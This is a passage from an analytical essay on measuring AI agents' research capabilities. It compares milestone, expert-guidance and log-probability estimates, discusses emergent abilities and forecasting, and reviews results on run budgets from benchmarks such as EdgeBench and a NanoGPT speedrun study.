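The milestone estimates were close to the strict success rates, and only one of those ten rates fell outside the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer mattered, seven of the ten true rates were above the interval. Some of these misses were small. On the Collatz task, the measured rate was 76% and the interval ended at 75.3%, a difference too small to establish with 100 runs. The misses on the freon and file puzzles were far too large to be due to chance.

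This happens because the milestone method counts only the routes that pass through the chosen milestones. An agent may do the steps in another order, skip one, or reach the answer in an unexpected way. In one case the researchers expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Research allows even more routes. Someone looking for a better training method might tune the learning rate before cleaning the data, or drop the original idea after a surprising result, and a fixed list of milestones would miss both routes.

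The estimate also depends on the starting point. In the script task, only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor, which made the second milestone harder. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the 1% of complete runs in which the agent passed both milestones. A good human solution can therefore make the milestone method overestimate an agent's success rate, though the method usually underestimates it.

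The expert method did much worse. It underestimated the true rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to how hard the tasks were for the agents. It gave the script task, which the agent completed 3% of the time, an estimated success rate four times that of the freon task, which the agent completed 91% of the time. The researchers also left out failed expert runs, which should have raised the estimates.

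The error is clearest in the doubling task, which has eight trivial steps. Even if the expert accepts the first completion every time, each step adds one bit, and eight bits correspond to a probability of 1/256, or 0.4%. This matches the reported estimate, but the agent actually succeeded 96% of the time.

The method is a form of importance sampling. An expert's choices make success more common, so the evaluator must correct for this by multiplying each result by a weight. The correct weight for a trajectory is p/q, where p is its probability when the agent acts alone and q is its probability under the expert's choices. If nearly every completion at a step makes progress, the expert changes little and the weight for that step should be close to 1, but the method's weight is never higher than 1/2.

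Højmark and colleagues argue that no table converting bits to success rates could fix this. Suppose an easy task requires 5 bits and a hard one requires 25. If the evaluator adds 20 trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", it also requires 25 bits but stays almost as easy. The table would then have to match 25 bits to two very different success rates. This argument seems right, and it means that expert bits can at best be used to compare models on the same task, as in Google's report.

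Both methods do reduce variance, meaning that their estimates change less from one repetition of the evaluation to the next. For milestones, the researchers prove that the variance is never higher than with the same number of complete runs, provided the task consists of those milestones. In the example with two milestones, each with a one in twenty chance of success, it is about a tenth as high. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the inequality also holds with the exact formula. They don't prove this for the expert method, and they could hardly have measured the effect with three runs per task.

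The same researchers also tried having the expert count how many of the sampled completions would make progress. If 8 out of 10 would, the step contributes a factor of about 0.8 rather than at most 1/2. This worked much better on most tasks, and the estimate for the doubling task was 98%. The estimate for the freon task was 24%, still well below the true rate. The researchers acknowledged that this method treats the remaining completions as permanent failures, although an agent might recover from some of them.

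### How a better model can score worse

A measure that is always too low could still be useful for comparing models if it were too low by the same amount for each. There are several reasons to doubt that this holds for a measure based on a reference trajectory.

Human wording is the most obvious source of error. People write comments, name variables and phrase their notes in ways that a model would not, and every unusual token lowers the measured probability. Much of this effect is the same for all models, but it can still reverse a ranking. A model that has just been trained on human text may imitate a researcher's notes better than a later version that does better research but writes more tersely.

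Using a model's own successful run as the reference would avoid the problem, but no such run exists for tasks that no model can complete. A stronger model's run could sometimes serve as the reference, but it would probably favour models trained in a similar way.

Current models also tend to write out some reasoning before they act. The probability of an action is then an average over all the reasoning the model might produce first:

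p(a | h) = Σ_r p(r | h) × p(a | h, r)

Suppose a model would take the right action 1% of the time without reasoning. Half of its possible reasoning raises that probability to 90%, and the other half leaves it at 1%, so the true probability of the action is about 46%. An evaluator who skips the reasoning would conclude that the step needs 6.6 bits of guidance, when it needs only 1.1.

A model that chooses the right action 10% of the time with or without reasoning would score 3.3 bits under both procedures. An evaluator who skipped the reasoning would rank the weaker model first. To avoid this, the evaluator can sample many pieces of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities, though this makes the method slower. Phuong and colleagues instead included reasoning in the human-written solution and counted its tokens, which makes the wording problem worse.

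Error recovery can reverse the ranking of two models even when the evaluator handles reasoning correctly. A reference trajectory usually goes straight to the solution, so its probability doesn't include runs in which the agent makes a mistake and then fixes it. Suppose a task has 20 steps. Model A gets each step right the first time with a probability of 80% and repairs 90% of its mistakes, so it gets through each step 98% of the time and completes the task 67% of the time. Model B gets only 75% of steps right the first time but repairs 98% of its mistakes, so it completes the task 90% of the time. The probability of a run without mistakes is 1.2% for A and 0.3% for B, so B scores almost two bits worse on this measure even though it completes the task more often.

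Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of agent. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, before and after such training. They put both versions in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. In a multi-step programming task, the trained version's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, the figure was 42.8%.

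The trained version was nonetheless the better agent. Given eight attempts, it solved 59.0% of the programming problems, compared with 48.3% for the original, and 72.4% of the games, compared with 61.6%. Its advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained version chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases. From the same faulty starting points, it solved 38.5% of the programming problems, compared with 22.9% for the original.

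The researchers graded the quality of actions in these tests and did not measure the probability of a reference trajectory, so they did not directly observe a better model scoring worse by that measure. But scoring each step of a clean solution would miss most of what this training improved. The experiment also used a small model and fairly short tasks, and larger models might gain more at each step.

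Training can also change a model's habits in ways unrelated to mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent took each of ten routes 0.2% of the time. Suppose training raises one route to 50% and reduces the other nine to 0.01% each. The success rate rises from 2% to just over 50%. But if the reference is one of those nine, its probability falls by a factor of 20, and the model appears 4.3 bits worse.

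Zhu and colleagues also measured how training changed the probabilities of whole trajectories on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For each successful run, they subtracted the log-probability under the original model from the log-probability under the trained one. The difference reached about 228 for runs by the trained model, but only 26 for runs by the original. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depended heavily on which model supplied the reference run. Both differences were positive, so in this experiment the change in habits exaggerated or hid part of the gain but did not reverse it.

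They suggest that the trained model had become better at linking ordinary actions into long successful runs. Their evidence is that its individual actions were fairly typical of the original model, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20 under that model, compared with 10.25 for the original's own actions. But these averages cover only the actions, whereas the figures of 228 and 26 also include the reasoning. Some of the gap between 228 and 26 may therefore reflect a new style of reasoning.

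The expert method has a related weakness. It adds at least one bit for every step, so a careful agent that needs no correction can score worse than one that needs it often. An agent that takes 8 large steps and needs the second completion each time scores about 21 bits, while one that takes 25 small steps, testing its code as it goes, scores 25 bits even if its first completion is always right.

### Use on AI research tasks

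No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a trajectory log-probability or an expert-bit score for AI research tasks in 2025 or 2026, although the long documents that companies release with their models could contain one. The closest earlier example is the "Implement paper" task from 2024, whose published bound is based on milestones.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses similar quantities for a different purpose. It records the log-probability of every token at each step of an agent's own run to judge how much confidence the result deserves. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability derives every measure from the scores that agents and people achieve at different levels of spending. Trajectory probabilities fall outside that approach, so their absence does not mean METR considered and rejected them.

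Developers would be well placed to try the method, since they have detailed records of their own research and access to their models' probabilities. They would have to use projects absent from the training data. A model that has memorised the record of an experiment will assign it a high probability, which reveals little about how the model would do on an experiment nobody has run yet.

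## Why steady improvement can look like no improvement

Agents can get better with every model generation while their score on a hard research task stays at zero. There is an argument that this is likely to happen, and that the score may then rise abruptly. It has four premises:

1. An agent completes a long task only if it gets many steps right.
2. The share of steps that agents get right rises gradually as models improve.
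3. The chance of getting every step right stays close to zero until that share is very high.
4. Training can turn an occasional success into a reliable one.

The first three premises imply a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The fourth makes the rise steeper, because a developer can start training an agent on the task once the agent occasionally succeeds at it.

### A task with fifty steps

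If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability rⁿ. For a task with 50 steps:

| Probability of getting a step right | Success rate | Chance that ten runs all fail | Bits of guidance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 99.99% | 16.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 95% | 7.6 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 45% | 3.7 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 1% | 1.5 |

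An evaluator who gives each agent ten runs will almost certainly see no successes at 0.80 and very probably none at 0.90. At 0.95, zero is still the most likely number of successes. At 0.98, the most likely number is three or four. Someone who saw only these scores would think that the agents barely improved over the first three generations and that the fourth was a breakthrough.

The log-probability of success can improve a lot while the success rate barely changes. When the per-step success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the log-probability improves by 8.5 bits, but ten runs can hardly distinguish the two agents. From 0.95 to 0.98, it improves by only 2.2 bits, but the overall success rate rises by 29 percentage points. Halving the per-step error rate roughly halves the log-probability, so the new overall success rate is about the square root of the old one. For example, a success rate of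 0.5% becomes about 7% after one halving and about 27% after another.

More runs would help at 0.90, where an evaluator can expect one success in about 190 runs. At 0.80, one success would take about 70,000 runs, or about 190 years of agent time if each run lasted a day.

### The same pattern in research tasks

The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a small test of this kind, in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. In the experiment, two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and a small neural network that sees only six pixels picks the winner.

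Each model had three attempts. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. The author also listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that models met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. Under pass-or-fail grading, these programs get the same score as GPT-3's, which went wrong almost immediately.

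This is a single task, which the author chose to illustrate the point. Newer models may also have seen the 2018 paper, or other people's code for it, more often in training. The test shows that the pattern can occur in research work, but it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

Larger benchmarks with graded scores also show progress even when agents are still far from succeeding. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports on one in which agents have to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, about six months later, scored 23.2%. Existing assistant versions of the raw models scored 51.1%. A pass/fail test of whether agents matched those versions might well have shown no progress.

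In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average but improved on the existing methods in only one of 15 runs, in which it also beat the human researchers' own solution. One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the next model could succeed many times more often without a clear change in the pass-or-fail results. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes a similar spread for earlier models. Most solutions scored close to zero, but o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found solutions to one code-optimisation problem that beat those of all nine human experts.

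The evidence that reliability per step rises gradually is weaker. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that this reliability increases with the size of open models, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size would account for about 13% of the differences between models. An evaluator therefore can't assume each new model will be a little more reliable than the last.

### The debate over sudden abilities

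Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper gives dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters.

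People can misread a flat score. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Their calculation is the one in the 50-step example, with tokens in place of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability about p^L. This treats tokens as independent, which they conceded is not really true.

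They then tested the idea on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on longer sums jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, performance improved steadily. The jump also disappeared when they kept the strict metric but added more test questions. The small models had been getting some sums right, but too few for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

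Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six tasks, models assigned the right answer a higher probability as they grew, even at sizes where their scores had not changed. The researchers considered this an incomplete explanation for the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Performance rose sharply once a model's average prediction error on ordinary text fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. This gives some support to OpenAI's idea of basing capability thresholds on perplexity, but developers would have to know the critical level for research ability before any model reached it.

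*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On addition problems longer than those in training, the copies' results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Some jumps therefore seem to be real changes in the model, at least in small models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

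A flat score can also come from averaging. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones, so the overall score barely changed. The score rose sharply when both groups were improving. An evaluator who reports one average for a mixed set of research tasks could miss a similar pattern.

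The dispute matters less for AI R&D than it might seem. A company finishes a research project only when every necessary step has worked, so complete successes are what speed up its research. A jump in complete successes would be just as dangerous even if another metric had risen smoothly beforehand. The smooth metric is valuable because it might give people time to prepare.

The log-probability a model gives the right answer can predict its benchmark score only if the score follows predictably from it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined how a log-probability becomes a multiple-choice score. For about 90% of the questions in a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. Dividing the right answer's probability by the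 total probability of the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A model can give the right answer more probability and still not choose it, because a wrong answer may gain even more. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 4% while that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 0.5% to 6%, the log-probability of the right answer improves by two bits, but the model now picks the wrong one. The same can happen to an agent whose software always takes the most probable token. This matters less when the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, because the agent then takes the right action 4% of the time even if a wrong action is more probable.

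### Forecasting from log pass rates

OpenAI used this kind of smooth trend to forecast the coding ability of GPT-4 before it had finished training the model. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, it measured how often smaller models solved problems from HumanEval, the programming problems on which it had earlier tested Codex. It then fitted the formula

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

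Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side, and that a small model needs 8 bits to solve a problem. The next three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, need 4, 2 and 1 bits. The four models' success rates are about 0.4%, 6%, 25% and 50%. The trend in bits is simple to extrapolate, but a straight line through the first two success rates would put the third at about 12% rather than 25%.

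The models behind the forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This is good evidence that log pass rates can reveal progress early, but the method needs some successes. OpenAI noted that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so it used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. The problems it excluded are the ones that most resemble hard research tasks. An agent that needs 70,000 runs per success has no measurable pass rate to put into the formula. A test would have to use easier versions of the task, milestones, or the probability of a reference solution, although that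 probability can greatly underestimate the agent's chance of success.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast across prompts instead of model sizes. They wanted to know whether any of, say, 90,000 prompts would make a model produce dangerous information when a few hundred test prompts had not. Their method has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, the evaluator measures the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. This may be far below 1%.
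2. The evaluator takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fits a line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
3. The evaluator extends the line to the number of prompts expected in actual use.

If the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million (10^6), and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^4), the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4. Extending this trend multiplies the exponent by two thirds for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast success rate is about 0.2% for the best of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the best of 100,000.

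In tests on chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts give false reassurance, so having fewer of them is a considerable improvement, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for a safety decision.

An evaluator of AI R&D could do something similar with research tasks by measuring success from a hundred different prompts or starting ideas, then estimating how well the best of 10,000 would do. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific short answer, which takes a single pass through the model. A research project is much longer and has many correct versions, so evaluators would have to run the agent to measure success. The test prompts would also need to resemble the ones researchers later use, and a company's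 best researchers may write much better prompts.

### Turning rare successes into reliable ones

Good evidence supports the premise that training can make rare successes reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

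Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The team took 25 problems that the original model rarely solved from an easier mathematics set, read its reasoning, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but did not give them new ways of reasoning.

This result suggests that flat scores can hide an agent that training could improve, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will take AI very far. If training mainly makes rare successes common, then an agent that solves a research task once in 200 attempts is a good candidate for training, but a ten-run test will probably record no successes.

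If an agent in group-based training gets each of a task's 50 steps right with a probability of 0.90, about 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a success for the training algorithm to reinforce. At 0.80, only about one group in 8,800 does. Training therefore becomes practical somewhere between these two probabilities, even though both agents would probably score zero in ten runs. Past that point, a developer could greatly raise the success rate by training the existing model on the task, without waiting for a new generation.

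The conclusion of Yue and colleagues would also offer some reassurance, because it implies that ordinary reinforcement learning should not much help a model that never succeeds in thousands of attempts. But *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method learns nothing from problems without a single correct attempt, but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this. The easier networks that Prakash and Buvanesh added to training are an example. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), training adds a few decisions that the original model would not make.

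These positions differ less than they appear to. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of hard problems seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while adding structure, such as easier problems or partial solutions, can give it new abilities. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's answers. The developer of the strongest model can't use this method because it has no stronger model to learn from, but its competitors may be able to.

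It is less clear whether this carries over to research agents. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models on mathematics, short programs and questions about images, and they said longer interaction with an environment might change the result. An agent that sees its experiment fail gets information that a model writing a proof doesn't have.

### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents fix

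The 50-step calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested a version of this assumption with ten models on tasks of increasing length. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If the assumption held, it would have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an error after making it.

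The formula was too optimistic for one model, but it seems to have been too pessimistic for the ten models as a group. Their average was 76.3% on short tasks, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. For long tasks, the formula predicts 34% (0.763⁴). Averaging over models of different ability explains some of this gap but probably not all of it. Long tasks may contain easier steps, or agents may be correcting some of their mistakes.

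When errors cluster in the same runs, as in the earlier example of the workable plan, the success rate can be much higher than the formula predicts. For example, an agent might get every step right in nine runs out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. It is right on 90% of steps, so the formula predicts a 0.5% success rate on a 50-step task, but the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

Reliability can also fall during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs but 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered after a mistake. Measuring reliability on short tasks would miss this decline. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) adds that agents start to fail at different task lengths in different domains, so a figure for web browsing may not apply to machine learning experiments.

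An agent that learns to fix its mistakes can improve even more abruptly than the formula suggests. If it still gets 90% of steps right the first time but learns to repair nine out of ten errors, its chance of getting through each step rises from 90% to 99%, and its success rate on 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 61%. This seems realistic, because Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped most with recovery from mistakes.

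### One hard step

The argument also assumes that the difficulty is spread over many steps. In research, much of it may lie in a single step, such as choosing an idea worth testing. An agent that picks a good idea 0.84% of the time and gets each of the other 49 steps right 99% of the time succeeds about 0.5% of the time. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time has the same success rate, and both need 7.6 bits of guidance.

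If the next generation halves the error rate on routine steps, the success rate of the agent with evenly spread difficulty rises from 0.5% to 7.7%, while that of the agent that struggles with ideas rises only to 0.7%. Even with perfect engineering, the agent that struggles with ideas could not get above 0.84%. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by looking at the number of bits for each step as well as the total.

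*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most research benchmarks use narrow tasks with easily checked results. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars in API credits, and concluded that agents could not yet do open-ended research. If the obstacle is judgement about which ideas are good, engineering scores could keep rising for years without leading to automated research.

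A hard step matters less when an agent can make many attempts and a computer can check the results. If each attempt has a 0.84% chance of a good idea and the engineering is flawless, 300 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. As with best-of-k scoring, repeated attempts help much more with speeding up code than with choosing research directions, so the argument about flat scores is strongest for long engineering projects.

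### Which measure gives the earlier warning

Log-probabilities give the earlier warning when an agent improves a little at many steps. Milestone scores can too, as long as the agent sometimes passes each milestone. If the per-step success rate in the 50-step example rose from 0.80 to 0.90, milestone scores would show a large improvement that would not show up in ten complete runs.

Outcome scores give the earlier warning when an agent finds a different route or learns to repair its mistakes. In the repair example, the success rate rises to 61%, but the probability of a flawless 50-step run is still only about 0.5% (7.6 bits).

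Log-probabilities can also raise a false alarm. They improve when a model has memorised the reference solution, when it has learned to imitate a researcher's wording, or when routine steps get easier but the hard one does not. Outcome scores raise false alarms through luck. An agent with a success rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. An evaluator who runs 20 such tasks ten times each should expect about one apparent breakthrough, and can check it by running that task again.

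The choice of measure also affects how much warning an alert threshold gives. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds slightly below its real ones. If a company treats a 36% success rate on the 50-step task as dangerous and sets its alert at 30%, the agent triggers the alert when its error rate per step falls to 2.4% and reaches the danger level at 2%. One modest improvement could take it past both. An alert at 7.6 bits would go off at an error rate of 10%, which would still have to fall by a factor of five to reach the danger level.

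## How much time, computing power and help the agent receives

The run budget is the time, tokens, computing power and number of attempts that an agent may use on a task. Evaluators also decide how much help to provide, such as a better scaffold, internet access or a reminder to keep working. A score is incomplete without this information because the same model can do much better or worse under different conditions.

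*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, shows how unequal time limits can make the weaker model look stronger. With equal time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 always scored higher on average than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 averaged 48.4 points out of 100 after 12 hours, slightly more than the 48.1 Opus 4.8 averaged after six.

The agent's time limit is separate from the evaluator's. An evaluator with three weeks of access to a model can't give an agent a three-week task, because setting up the test and checking the results also take time. But the evaluator can run many agents in parallel, so their total running time may far exceed three weeks.

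### Why people overtake agents on larger budgets

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. METR (2026) later reported that agents did better than people on small time budgets and worse on large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents reproduce published AI papers, showed the same pattern.

METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, but the rest hang too high, and a second run adds little because the apples it can reach are mostly gone. If an agent gained 10 points in its first two hours and nothing afterwards, while a person gained one point per hour, the agent would lead by 10 to 2 after two hours. They would be level after ten hours, and the person would lead by 32 to 10 after 32 hours.

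Short runs can therefore understate how much an agent would eventually achieve, but overstate its ability relative to people's, because people often need hours just to understand a problem.

Google DeepMind used RE-Bench to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the company's thresholds for AI R&D (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). It left out two tasks that require internet access and allowed a total of 32 hours on each of the other five, split into 16 attempts of two hours, and scored the best attempt. On one task it used the average score instead, because agents can't see their scores there and so couldn't tell which attempt was best. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still substantially below the company's alert threshold.

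An agent can achieve more in one long run than in several short runs with the same total time. The ByteDance researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. In the continuous run, the agent could build on its earlier work and feedback, but it started each short run from nothing. If Gemini 3 Pro benefits from continuity in the same way, Google DeepMind's format of sixteen two-hour attempts understated what it could do in 32 continuous hours. An older model might benefit less, since an agent that tends to get stuck gains more from a fresh start.

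### How scores grow during a run

The tasks in *EdgeBench* cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, office work, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts needed an estimated 57 hours per task on average. Agents have at least 12 hours, and they can submit work for grading along the way and learn from the feedback. Five models made three 12-hour attempts at each task, with these average scores:

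| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

A two-hour test would have ranked the five models correctly, but it would have missed about a quarter of the 12-hour score for most of them and 30% for GLM-5.1.

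The averages closely follow a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time since the start of the run, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β determines how steeply the score rises. A rough fit to the Opus 4.8 scores in the table gives a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 49 minutes and a β of 1. With these values, the formula gives a score of 39.0 after two hours, 51.5 after 12 and 53.2 after 24, so a second 12 hours would add less than two points.

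The ByteDance researchers derive the curve from two assumptions. The first is that finishing parts of a task helps the agent complete the rest. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), so progress is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when little remains. The second is that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required, so progress depends on the logarithm of time.

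When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the averages for the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point. An evaluator with many tasks can therefore stop the runs about halfway and still estimate the 12-hour average quite well.

This doesn't work for a single task, where scores often stay flat for hours and then jump. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, and the largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. An evaluator who stopped the run after four hours would have missed that jump and had little reason to expect it.

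The curve fits less well with fewer tasks, so an evaluator with five or seven AI R&D tasks can't rely on it much. The researchers also expect it to fail when a single obstacle blocks further progress, as might happen with an agent that codes well but rarely has a good research idea. The curve still fitted when they extended some runs to 72 hours, but those runs covered only 18 tasks and two models. The fitted ceiling describes what seems attainable in runs of the lengths they tested, and an agent with a better scaffold or much more time could exceed it.

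### Runs that last for days

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as little time as possible. METR (2026) considers such contests useful evidence about AI R&D because the work resembles real model training and the history of entries shows roughly how much human effort each improvement took. Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes, and gains in that version come mostly from better optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training.

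Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 agent runs on the optimiser version with 18 models. Each agent had eight H200s, a type of high-end AI chip, and no internet access. The longest run lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a training script that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human entry, which the organisers had not yet accepted, needed 2,600. These are the shares of that 690-step gap that six of the models closed in their best runs:

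| Model | Closed after 24 hours | Closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 days |

A one-day limit would have hidden half of Fable 5's progress and more than half of Kimi K3's. It would also have ranked Sonnet 5 above Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 finished well ahead. This reversal is weak evidence at best. The two models were only 60 steps apart after a day, when two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps, and Opus 4.8 ran for a day longer than Sonnet 5.

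Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. This saves a lot of computing power, but it discards any run that started slowly and would have finished well.

Stronger models made better use of the extra time. After adding an improvement, they checked whether the earlier ones still helped, and went back to ideas that had failed under an older version of the script. Fable 5 gained another 31 steps from one such late re-test. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, or because their own code had crashed. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when every model's best run had the same amount of time, number of experiments or number of output tokens, so longer runs alone don't explain their lead.

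Even the best runs didn't produce a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because the models are limited or because the contest rewards many small gains. Closing 82% of the gap is impressive engineering, but it is weak evidence that Fable 5 could come up with an important new idea in AI.

Developers' own tests seem to be much smaller. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's automated AI R&D test has agents optimise a model on a machine with ordinary processors. Prime Intellect also says OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the timed version of the speedrun for less than a day with a single H100, an older chip than the H200. That test used under 24 chip-hours, compared with about 1,700 for the Fable 5 run.

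In July 2026, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers in automated AI R&D, and said that METR's external tests were consistent with this. Both conclusions may well be correct, and neither necessarily depends on a single test. But GPT-5.6 Sol nearly doubled its progress between the first and sixth day in Prime Intellect's test, so a test that ends within a day could easily understate what the model can do.

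### Comparing agents and people by cost

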